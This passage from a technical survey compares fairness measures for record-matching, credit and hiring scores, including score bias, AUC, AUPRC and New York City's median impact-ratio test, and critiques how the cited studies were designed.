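| Ditto (neural) | .59 | .85 | .77 | .94 |
| Random forest | .96 | .89 | .98 | .99 |
| Naive Bayes | .99 | .99 | .03 | .58 |

Naive Bayes satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, yet 97% of the matches it predicts among academics in China are wrong. Ditto's precision is also lower for China, where it misses 41% of the true matches, compared with 15% for Germany.

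Part of the precision gap comes from the way Shahbazi and colleagues built the data. China was already the larger group, and to widen the difference in size they removed 80% of the non-matching pairs that included an academic in Germany. If they chose those pairs at random and also removed them from the test data, this eliminated about 80% of the false matches for Germany but none of the true ones. Without the removal, Ditto would have made about 30 wrong matches for Germany for every 94 correct ones, instead of 6. Its precision for Germany would have been .76, almost the same as for China. Naive Bayes would still have had much lower precision for China (.03) than for Germany (.22). The TPRs do not depend on the number of non-matches, so they are better evidence that Ditto treated the groups differently.

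The other dataset imitates a no-fly list. Black people make up 20% of the passengers but 52% of the list. A neural matcher called GNEM found 84% of the true matches for both Black and white people, but 17% of the matches it declared for Black people were wrong, compared with 9% for white people. For another matcher, MCAN, these error rates were 19% and 5%. The 14-point difference is within the limit of 20, but the rate for Black people is nearly four times the rate for white people.

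Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that Black passengers are more likely to be wrongly stopped. These percentages alone do not show that, because the chance of being wrongly stopped also depends on how many matches the system declares per passenger. The conventional machine-learning matchers made no errors on this dataset, so the disparity was avoidable.

### One threshold for everyone

Shahbazi and colleagues also varied the threshold. Judged by TPR on a benchmark of songs, Ditto was fair to every group at .60 but unfair to seven at .65. They conclude that neural matchers are more sensitive to the threshold than conventional ones. But the test set has only about 27 true matches, and the groups are overlapping genres such as country and honky-tonk, so a few missed matches could make a matcher look unfair to several groups at once.

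Developers usually choose a matcher's threshold by testing several on a separate set of labelled pairs. If they choose the threshold with the highest overall F1, the larger group has more influence on the choice. Overall F1 is a weighted mean of the groups' F1s, and each group's weight is the number of its true matches plus the number of matches the system declares for it. A majority with 900 true matches will therefore usually have more weight than a minority with 100.

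| | Threshold of .50 | Threshold of .70 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: true matches found, false matches | 860, 140 | 820, 40 |
| Minority: true matches found, false matches | 90, 10 | 60, 2 |
| Majority F1 | .91 | .93 |
| Minority F1 | .90 | .74 |
| Overall F1 | .905 | .916 |

The developer would choose .70, although it raises the share of missed matches in the minority from 10% to 40%.

In *Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods*, Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) compared matching methods on 8.7 million voter records from North Carolina. They added errors to the records, including errors typical of each racial group, and set each method to miss 20% of true matches across all groups combined. With conventional methods, white voters always had the lowest share of missed matches. Giving more weight to agreement on rare names reduced the gaps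 between groups. A model that also used the characteristics of first names reduced them most in the most realistic test, with a modest increase in false matches.

### Recent audits of patient records and language models

Hospitals and health agencies need matches that are both complete and correct, so auditors of patient records often report TPR, precision and F1 together. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers judge each of 62,000 pairs of records from four sources in Indiana. A third reviewer settled the 3.9% of pairs on which they disagreed.

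| Grouped by | TPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | .70 to .97 | above .82 |
| Sex | .76 to .98 | .84 to .97 |
| Race | .85 to .99 | .85 to .99 |
| Ethnicity | .85 to .99 | .88 to .99 |

These ranges cover several databases as well as several groups, so they overstate the differences between groups within one database. The paper also gives the lowest TPR for race as .58 in one place and .85 in another. The .58 cannot be right if every F1 is at least .85, because F1 cannot exceed 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR), which is .73 for a TPR of .58.

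The audit has two other limitations. Barboi and colleagues ran the matching algorithm separately within each group, but a hospital would normally run it once on all patients. They also assigned a pair to a racial group only if both records gave the same race. Results varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting information, and in the statewide hospital data about 62% of records had no race listed. The results by race therefore leave out many of the patients for whom matching is least reliable.

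Some newer matchers produce no score. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using language models to match records, in 1,215 training runs on nine datasets of products, publications, books and films. Two of the methods give each pair a score, while in the third the model reads both records and answers yes or no. A developer can turn the probabilities of those two answers into a score, but Zhang and colleagues used the answer itself, as a user would. Without scores, the matcher has only one TPR and one FPR for each group, so an auditor has to rely on error rates, precision and F1.

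Language models did very well on the sanctions data, where the best had an F1 of .99. But Smith and colleagues found that they struggled with pairs in which one record used the Latin alphabet and the other used a different script, such as Cyrillic or Arabic. These make up only 3.8% of the pairs. An F1 of .99 allows errors in about 1.5% of all pairs, so a matcher could have that score and misclassify about 40% of the cross-script pairs, if it made no other errors. The F1 on those pairs would be a much better measure than the overall F1 of how well a matcher works for a bank's customers from Russia or Egypt.

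### The area under the precision-recall curve

A developer who cares about precision but hasn't chosen a threshold can plot precision against recall (TPR) at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUPRC). Many researchers recommend AUPRC over AUC when positives are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024) argue that this recommendation is wrong in general and can harm groups with low base rates. They found 128 papers that make it, 31 of them without citing a source.

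They begin by writing both areas in the same form, with t as the score of a random positive:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases that score above t].

Few cases score above a high t, so dividing by their share gives false positives near the top more weight. In the two-group example, the bank's ranking of all sixteen applicants puts a defaulter in group B at .85 directly above a good borrower at .80, and a defaulter in group A at .55 directly above a good borrower at .50. Swapping either pair raises the pooled AUC by .016, but correcting the mistake in group B raises the AUPRC by .031, while correcting the one in group A raises it by only .010.

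If a group has a low base rate and calibrated scores, few of its members score highly, so most mistakes near the top involve the other group. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most becomes almost certain to involve only members of the other group. A developer who chooses models by AUPRC will therefore tend to favour improvements for the group with more positives.

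McDermott and colleagues simulated this with base rates of 5% and 1% and an initial AUC of about .85 in both groups. When they repeatedly chose changes that raised overall AUC, both groups improved. When they chose changes that raised AUPRC instead, the group with more positives improved much more, and in one version the other group's AUC fell. The simulations used only 100 or 200 cases per group, so the group with the 1% base rate had only one or two positives. Averaging the results over 20 random datasets reduced the noise but did not make the setting realistic.

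Tests on four real datasets, grouped by sex and by race, gave mixed results where base rates were similar. AUPRC's tendency to favour the group with more positives grew with the difference in base rates (a rank correlation of .71, p = .047). That supports the theory, but there were only eight comparisons.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for sharing scarce resources among several groups, and AUPRC for tasks such as choosing drug candidates, where only the top of the list matters and fairness between groups does not arise. But a pooled AUC can also reward a model for using group membership, as in the earlier example of a score based only on group membership. Calculating AUPRC separately for each group prevents one group's mistakes from taking priority over another's, but the results are hard to compare because a random score's AUPRC equals the group's base rate, which would be about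 .50 in one group and .10 in another.

### New York City's median test

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Some tools give candidates a score but no threshold. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) supplied one in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023): the median score of all applicants. The auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median, and then

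impact ratio = scoring rate of the group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group.

The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). Employers must publish the ratios, but the rule sets no minimum ratio. Many auditors borrow the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines and treat a ratio below .80 as a warning of discrimination.

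The test measures demographic parity at the threshold that half of all applicants exceed. It is practical because it needs no true labels, and an employer never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. Without those labels, however, it cannot show whether a tool wrongly rejects more good candidates from one group than another.

In the two-group example, the median is .575. Three of the eight applicants in group A and five of the eight in group B score above it, so group A's impact ratio is .375/.625 = .60. But an employer who interviewed only the two highest scorers would choose both from group A. The test does detect a shift in one group's scores. Halving every score in group B would leave six applicants in A and two in B above the new median, and B's ratio would be .33.

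Small groups make the ratios unstable. In the official example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Men who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander tie for the highest scoring rate, 75%, but there are only four of them. If one of the three who scored above the median had scored below it, the group's ratio would have been .67 instead of 1.00. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

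In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that a single threshold cannot detect bias reliably. They work at Holistic AI, a company that also warned the city that scores with two peaks could make the test's results misleading. If two groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50 but standard deviations of 5 and 15, half of each group scores above the median, so both impact ratios are 1.00. But an employer with a cut-off of 65 would accept 16% of the group with the larger standard deviation and only 0.1% of the other.

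They also studied 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored with ten models, using a cut-off of 50 out of 100. Comparing the median test with the actual cut-off by sex and by ethnicity gave 20 cases. In four, the two disagreed on whether a group's ratio was below .80. One disagreement was trivial, with ratios of .800 and .786. In two others, candidates of two or more ethnicities had ratios of .85 and .88 at the median but only .75 and .78 at the actual cut-off. When an employer has a fixed cut-off, an audit should use it. When there is none, an auditor can average the gaps over many thresholds, as *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* does.

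Researchers also use impact ratios to test language models. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the lowest ratio by race was .774 for GPT-4o, .773 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and .809 for DeepSeek R1. The margins of error were between .04 and .07, so the results do not show which of the three would meet a standard of .80. A purpose-built hiring model had ratios of at least .906.

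### Comparing the measures

In the table below, a measure is affected by the base rate if it can change when a group's share of positives changes while its TPR and FPR at every threshold stay the same. Cross-group order is how members of one group rank against members of another.

| Measure compared between groups | Needs a threshold | Affected by base rate | Reflects cross-group order | Reflects calibration |
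|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR or FPR | Yes | No | Only around a shared threshold | No |
| Precision | Yes | Yes | Only around a shared threshold | Partly: it should equal the average score of the cases above the threshold |
| F1 | Yes | Yes | Only around a shared threshold | No |
| New York City scoring rate | Yes, the median | Yes | Only around the median | No |
| Within-group AUC | No | No | No | No |
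| Cross-group AUC (xAUC) | No | No, unless someone recalibrates the scores | Yes | No |
| ABROCA | No | No | No | No |
| Within-group AUPRC | No | Yes | No | No |
| Calibration within groups | No | Yes | Indirectly: shifting one group's scores breaks it | Yes |

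## Measuring the difference between whole score distributions

An auditor who does not know the threshold can calculate the gap between two groups' rates at every threshold and average the gaps. Moslemi and Milani call the result score bias. For a rate Φ,

score bias = ∫₀¹ |Φ_A(t) − Φ_B(t)| dt.

A score bias of zero means that, at every threshold, demographic parity holds if Φ is the rate of positive decisions, and equal opportunity holds if Φ is the TPR. For equalized odds, Moslemi and Milani add the score biases for TPR and FPR.

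In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues at the US credit card company Discover explain that lenders usually have to assess a score's fairness before anyone has chosen a threshold.

### The distance between sorted scores

There is a simple way to calculate the integral. Sort each group's positives by score, pair the highest in one group with the highest in the other, and so on down the list, then average the distances. In the two-group example:

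| Good borrowers | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | .95 | .90 | .50 | .45 |
| Group B | .80 | .75 | .70 | .65 |
| Distance | .15 | .15 | .20 | .20 |

The average distance, which is the score bias for TPR, is .175, although the AUC gap is zero. The same calculation gives .1375 for FPR (using the defaulters) and .106 for the rate of positive decisions (using everyone). If the groups differ in size, the auditor compares scores at the same percentile.

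The two calculations agree because both measure the area between the groups' curves of TPR against threshold. The integral adds up the vertical gaps between the curves, which are differences in TPR, while sorting adds up the horizontal gaps, which are differences in score. This area is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance because it is the least that scores must move on average to turn one distribution into the other.

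*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proved this equality and added a third interpretation. Suppose the bank replaced the scores of group B's good borrowers with those of group A's good borrowers, kept group B's borrowers in the same order, and then picked a threshold at random. On average, 17.5% of its decisions about group B's good borrowers would change.

Jiang and colleagues used the measure for demographic parity. In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022), Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues extended it to TPR and FPR and called the result distributional parity. Kwegyir-Aggrey published the critique of AUC a year later. Moslemi and Milani's score bias is the same measure applied to record matching.

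Comparing average scores is simpler but misses much of the difference between the distributions. Good borrowers average .70 in group A and .725 in group B, a difference of .025. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on US employment data with a penalty for any difference between men's and women's average scores. The difference in averages fell by 94%, but the score bias for positive decisions fell by only 54%, from 7.12 to 3.30 points.

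### What score bias detects that AUC does not

Halving every score in group B leaves the AUC gap at zero but raises the score bias for TPR from .175 to .34. Cross-group AUC also changes under that shift, but other shifts can leave it unchanged. Suppose all the good borrowers in group A score .90, all those in group B score .60, and every defaulter scores .20. All four AUCs, within and across groups, are 1, and the ROC curves are identical. Yet the score bias for TPR is .30, and a bank with a threshold of .70 would reject every good borrower in group B.

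*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) proves that if the score biases for TPR and FPR are both zero, the groups' ROC curves match and so do their cross-ROC curves. The example shows that the reverse does not hold. Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, conclude that their measures outperform those based on ROC curves. Their measures are stricter, but this only helps if someone might use the thresholds where the groups differ. In the example, a bank with a threshold of .50 would make no mistakes in either group.

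### Score bias in record matching

Moslemi and Milani tested five neural matchers (DeepMatch, HierGAT, DITTO, EMTransform and HierMatch) on seven public benchmarks. None of the benchmarks records a sensitive attribute, so they defined a minority by some feature of the records, as earlier researchers had done.

| Benchmark | A pair is in the minority if either record has | Test pairs | True matches |
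|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | "Red" in the beer's name | 91 | 14 |
| iTunes-Amazon | The genre "Dance" | 109 | 27 |
| Fodors-Zagat | The restaurant type "Asian" | 190 | 22 |
| Walmart-Amazon | The category "printers" | 2,049 | 193 |
| Amazon-Google | Microsoft as manufacturer | 2,293 | 234 |
| DBLP-ACM | An author with a female first name | 2,473 | 444 |
| DBLP-Google Scholar | The *VLDB Journal* as venue | 5,742 | 1,070 |

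Only DBLP-ACM groups records by a human characteristic, gender, which is inferred from first names. A matcher that does badly on one of the other groups, such as Microsoft products, isn't discriminating against people. Moslemi and Milani say that these groups test whether the method can find and repair a disparity, whatever its source.

Some of the disparities were large, such as HierGAT's score bias for TPR of 15 percentage points on Amazon-Google. The reported score biases for TPR on DBLP-ACM were much smaller, between 0.4 and 1.6 points, so the study offers little evidence that these matchers treat women's publications worse.

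Gaps at single thresholds varied widely. In the earlier example of DeepMatch on Amazon-Google, the score bias for TPR, which summarizes the whole range of thresholds, was 4.40 points, but the gap at a threshold of .10 was 14 points. A user planning to set the threshold there could not learn of the larger gap from the score bias alone.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration*, compares score bias with the xAUC disparity. On Amazon-Google, HierMatcher (the same matcher as HierMatch) had a TPR gap of 33 points at a threshold of 0.50 and 11 points at 0.90. Its score bias for TPR was 17.6 points, but its xAUC disparity was only 0.6 points. This can happen when a matcher gives one group's true matches middling scores and the other's very high ones, while nearly all non-matches score close to zero. The true matches in both groups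 still outrank the non-matches, but a threshold of 0.50 misses many more of them in the group with middling scores.

### Aligning the two groups' scores

Moslemi and Milani propose two ways to repair a matcher's scores without retraining it. The simpler one, called Calib, aims for demographic parity at every threshold. It works as follows:

1. Score a sample of pairs, add a little random noise to break ties, and sort the scores separately for each group.
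2. Find where a new pair's score falls within its own group, such as 30% of the way down the list.
3. Look up the score at the same position in the other group's list.
4. Replace the pair's score with the average of the two, weighted by the groups' shares of the sample.

The procedure needs no true labels. It gives both groups the same score distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter, which is the shared distribution that changes the scores least. Any remaining bias comes from sampling error and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller group's sample.

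The groups in the two-group example are the same size, so each new score is a simple average. A plus sign marks an applicant who would repay.

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95+ | .85 | .90 |
| 2 | .90+ | .80+ | .85 |
| 3 | .60 | .75+ | .675 |
| 4 | .55 | .70+ | .625 |
| 5 | .50+ | .65+ | .575 |
| 6 | .45+ | .40 | .425 |
| 7 | .20 | .30 | .25 |
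| 8 | .10 | .15 | .125 |

After the repair, the score bias is zero for positive decisions and falls from .175 to .106 for TPR. But at a threshold of .62, the bank makes five good loans and three bad ones, compared with six good and one bad before. It lends to two defaulters in group A whom it used to reject, and rejects a good borrower in group B whom it used to accept.

Calib keeps everyone in the same order within their own group, so both within-group AUCs are still .75 and the AUC gap does not change. Both cross-group AUCs fall to .75, which lowers the pooled AUC from .844 to .75. The drop was much smaller in the matching experiments, where Calib lowered the pooled AUC by at most 1.01 percentage points across four matchers on Amazon-Google and DBLP-Google Scholar.

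Calib also looked very effective at its main task partly because of how Moslemi and Milani tested it. They sorted the scores of the test pairs and then measured the bias on the same pairs, so the two distributions had to match almost exactly. On each of four benchmarks, DeepMatch and DITTO started with different score biases but ended with the same one, such as .09 points on Amazon-Google.

Sorting the scores of the training pairs instead is a harder test. On Amazon-Google, this reduced DeepMatch's score bias for positive decisions from 8.90 points to 1.13. On iTunes-Amazon, it barely changed DeepMatch's score bias and raised DITTO's from 10.75 to 13.89. Moslemi and Milani warn that a poorly chosen sample can make the bias worse.

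### Why alignment can increase error-rate gaps

Equalizing the rate of positive decisions across groups can make their error rates unequal when base rates differ. Suppose a perfect matcher gives every true match a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. Each group has 1,000 pairs, with 100 true matches in the majority and 20 in the minority.

Calib leaves the top 20 pairs in each group at 1 and gives the next 80 a score of .50. Those 80 pairs are all true matches in the majority and all non-matches in the minority. A threshold above .50 now misses 80% of the majority's matches and none of the minority's. The score bias for equalized odds rises from 0 to .44, although the AUC within each group is still 1.

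The example also shows that Calib's name is misleading. A score of .50 now always means a match in one group and a non-match in the other, so the scores are no longer calibrated within groups.

Something similar happened to HierGAT on Amazon-Google. These are its score biases in percentage points.

| HierGAT on Amazon-Google | Original | After Calib | After C-Calib |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 14.97 | 26.15 | 6.24 |
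| FPR | 4.53 | 4.77 | 1.15 |
| Equalized odds (the sum) | 19.50 | 30.92 | 7.39 |

The minority's TPR was originally lower than the majority's. Calib raised the minority's TPR and lowered the majority's so much that the majority's ended up lower. Calib cannot avoid this because it ignores the labels. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) reports the related problem that methods aiming for overall demographic parity do not necessarily achieve it among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

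### Aligning likely matches and likely non-matches separately

The last column of the table comes from Moslemi and Milani's other algorithm, C-Calib. Ideally, it would align true matches with true matches and non-matches with non-matches, but it has no match labels, so it uses the scores to estimate which pairs are matches. It finds the clusters of scores near 0 and 1, sets a cut-off γ midway between their centres, and runs Calib separately on the pairs above and below γ.

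Moslemi and Milani illustrate both algorithms with nine majority pairs and six minority pairs. A new majority pair has a score of .34. Calib takes a weighted average of the majority score at that position, .31, and the corresponding minority score, .46, which gives an adjusted score of .37. C-Calib sets γ at .57 and compares the pair only with others below that threshold. The corresponding minority score is then .39, and the adjusted score is about .34, almost the same as the original.

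C-Calib reduced equalized-odds bias more consistently than Calib, and lowered the pooled AUC by no more than 0.28 points on the same two benchmarks. However, it relies on the matcher's own predictions. Moslemi and Milani prove that its remaining bias depends on both the sample size and the share of pairs that fall on the wrong side of γ. If the matcher gives low scores to many of a minority's true matches, C-Calib will treat them as non-matches.

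It also can't correct those errors. An average of scores below γ is also below γ, so apart from the added noise, no pair crosses the cut-off. A user whose threshold is γ would make the same decisions before and after the repair, and the TPR gap would stay the same. C-Calib also preserves the order within each group, so the AUC gap would again not change.

### Moving scores part of the way

A developer can also apply only part of a repair. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use a method called geometric repair, which replaces each score s with

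(1 − λ) × s + λ × (fully aligned score),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Full alignment is best for demographic parity, but a smaller λ may give a lower score bias for TPR. They prove that this bias is a convex function of λ, so a simple search will find the minimum, although it needs labelled data. In one test that predicted income and compared racial groups, the best λ was about .73.

*Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* applied geometric repair to record matching, with these results on Amazon-Google in percentage points.

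| Matcher | TPR score bias, before and after | xAUC disparity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 12.40, 5.83 | 2.26, 2.23 |
| HierGAT | 17.33, 11.60 | .41, 9.13 |
| DeepMatcher | 11.74, 10.34 | 5.62, 5.68 |
| HierMatcher | 17.58, 8.03 | .61, .87 |

The repair reduced the score bias for every matcher but sharply increased HierGAT's xAUC disparity, so the two measures would lead an auditor to opposite conclusions about HierGAT's repair. The pre-repair figures differ from those in the later study partly because this paper excluded pairs with one minority and one majority record.

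All three repairs require each case's group to adjust its score. That may be acceptable for product listings, but Miroshnikov and colleagues say the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from using a person's protected status this way. Lenders can still measure score bias by using surnames and addresses to estimate each applicant's group.

### Dependence on the scale

Score bias changes when the scores are rescaled, even if the ranking stays the same. If the bank squares all sixteen scores in the two-group example, the score bias for TPR rises from .175 to .243, even though the bank would make the same loans if it also squared its thresholds.

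A dishonest bank could use this to hide a disparity. In the two-group example, the TPRs are equal at thresholds between .70 and .75. The bank could stretch that range to cover .01 to .99 and squeeze the other scores into the two ends. The score bias would fall below .01 without any change in the ranking. Becker and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation.

Standardized score bias replaces each score with its rank in the whole population. In the two-group example, group A's good borrowers are 6th, 7th, 15th and 16th from the bottom, and group B's are 10th to 13th. Paired in order, they are an average of 3.5 places apart out of 16, so the standardized score bias for TPR is .219. Squaring or stretching everyone's scores can't change it. Halving only group B's scores raises it to .375, because that changes how the groups rank against each other.

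Han and colleagues also argue that a fairness measure should not depend on the scale of the scores. They propose one based on the area between the two groups' density curves, which show how common each score is. Rescaling the scores does not change this measure, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. If everyone in one group scored .50 and everyone in the other scored .51, it would take its maximum value, just as if the scores were 0 and 1. It is also harder to estimate from a small sample, because the auditor first has to smooth the scores into a curve.

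Scores are sometimes better than ranks. If a lender sets each customer's interest rate directly from the score, a difference of .10 costs the same no matter how many people scored in between. Unlike the standardized version, the original score bias reflects that cost.

### Which thresholds count

The original score bias gives equal weight to every threshold between 0 and 1, including those nobody would use. The standardized version averages the gap over thresholds set at randomly chosen people's scores, so it gives more weight to ranges where many people score. Becker and colleagues compared the two on the census income data, grouped by sex.

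| Model | TPR, original | FPR, original | TPR, standardized | FPR, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .161 | .118 | .107 | .164 |
| Logistic regression without sex | .104 | .098 | .069 | .121 |
| XGBoost | .087 | .101 | .057 | .143 |

For logistic regression, the TPR bias is larger than the FPR bias on the original measure but smaller on the standardized one. Most people in the data earn less than $50,000 and have low scores, so standardization gives more weight to low thresholds.

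Standardization would work badly for record matching. About 90% of the test pairs in Amazon-Google are non-matches, and most of these probably score near zero. If the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen pair, it would therefore usually be so low that the matcher finds nearly every true match in both groups. The standardized TPR bias could be tiny even if the TPR gap at a threshold of .50 were large.

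An auditor who knows roughly where the threshold will be can average the gap over that range instead. In the two-group example, the average TPR gap is .50 for thresholds between .50 and .65 but zero for thresholds between .70 and .75.

Any average can hide a large gap at one threshold, so Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also report the worst gap. In their comparison of racial groups, the original model had an average TPR gap of .219 and a worst gap of .430. Geometric repair reduced these to .025 and .068. Full alignment by Jiang and colleagues' method did almost as well on average, at .028, but its worst gap was .129. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is based on the worst gap, among the alternative measures for demographic parity. This distance does not depend on the score scale, because rescaling everyone's scores moves the worst gap to another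 threshold without changing its size.

### Which group loses

Score bias uses absolute values, so it does not show which group is worse off. Becker and colleagues, like Miroshnikov and colleagues, therefore split it into two parts, one for the thresholds that favour each group. In the two-group example, thresholds that favour group B contribute .10 to the score bias for TPR, and those that favour group A contribute .075. An auditor who reports both figures, rather than only the total of .175, shows the bank that each group is favoured at some thresholds.

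In the census data, women's ROC curve was higher than men's over almost the whole range, so 98% of ABROCA, the area between the curves, favoured women. But women had lower true and false positive rates than men at every shared threshold. The logistic regression separated high earners from low earners more accurately among women than among men, yet it gave high-earning women lower scores than high-earning men.

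Becker and colleagues also analysed the actual COMPAS scores, which Kallus and Zhou had not used. They reversed the scale so that a high score favours the defendant. The ABROCA between Black and white defendants was only .016, which could easily be due to chance (p = .31). That is consistent with Northpointe's claim that the tool ranked defendants about equally well within each race. But the standardized score bias was .161 for TPR and .154 for FPR, both entirely against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were therefore 16 percentage points less likely, on average, than white defendants to score above a shared threshold.

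Small samples can make the direction of a measured bias unreliable. On German credit data, a model that used sex had a TPR bias of .083, nearly all of it against women. After Becker and colleagues removed sex from the model, the bias fell to .048 and mostly favoured women. But they had only 300 test cases, and a bias of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .32). Like ABROCA, score bias tends to be above zero even when the groups are the same.

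### Calibrated scores and base rates

Score bias is no better than AUC at distinguishing a faulty score from a real difference between groups. If a score is calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate. The score bias for positive decisions is at least as large as the difference between the groups' average scores, so it is also at least as large as the difference in their base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' result also implies that when base rates differ, a calibrated score can't have zero bias for both TPR and FPR unless it predicts perfectly.

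In the calibrated example, where half of group A and a fifth of group B have a steady job, the base rates are .50 and .32. The score bias is .18 for positive decisions, .18 for TPR and .08 for FPR, although the bank has used its information correctly.

Calib would remove the bias in positive decisions by raising the scores of 300 people in group B from .20 to .50 and lowering the scores of 300 people in group A from .80 to .50. A bank with a threshold of .50 would then lend to 300 more people in group B, and 240 of them would default.
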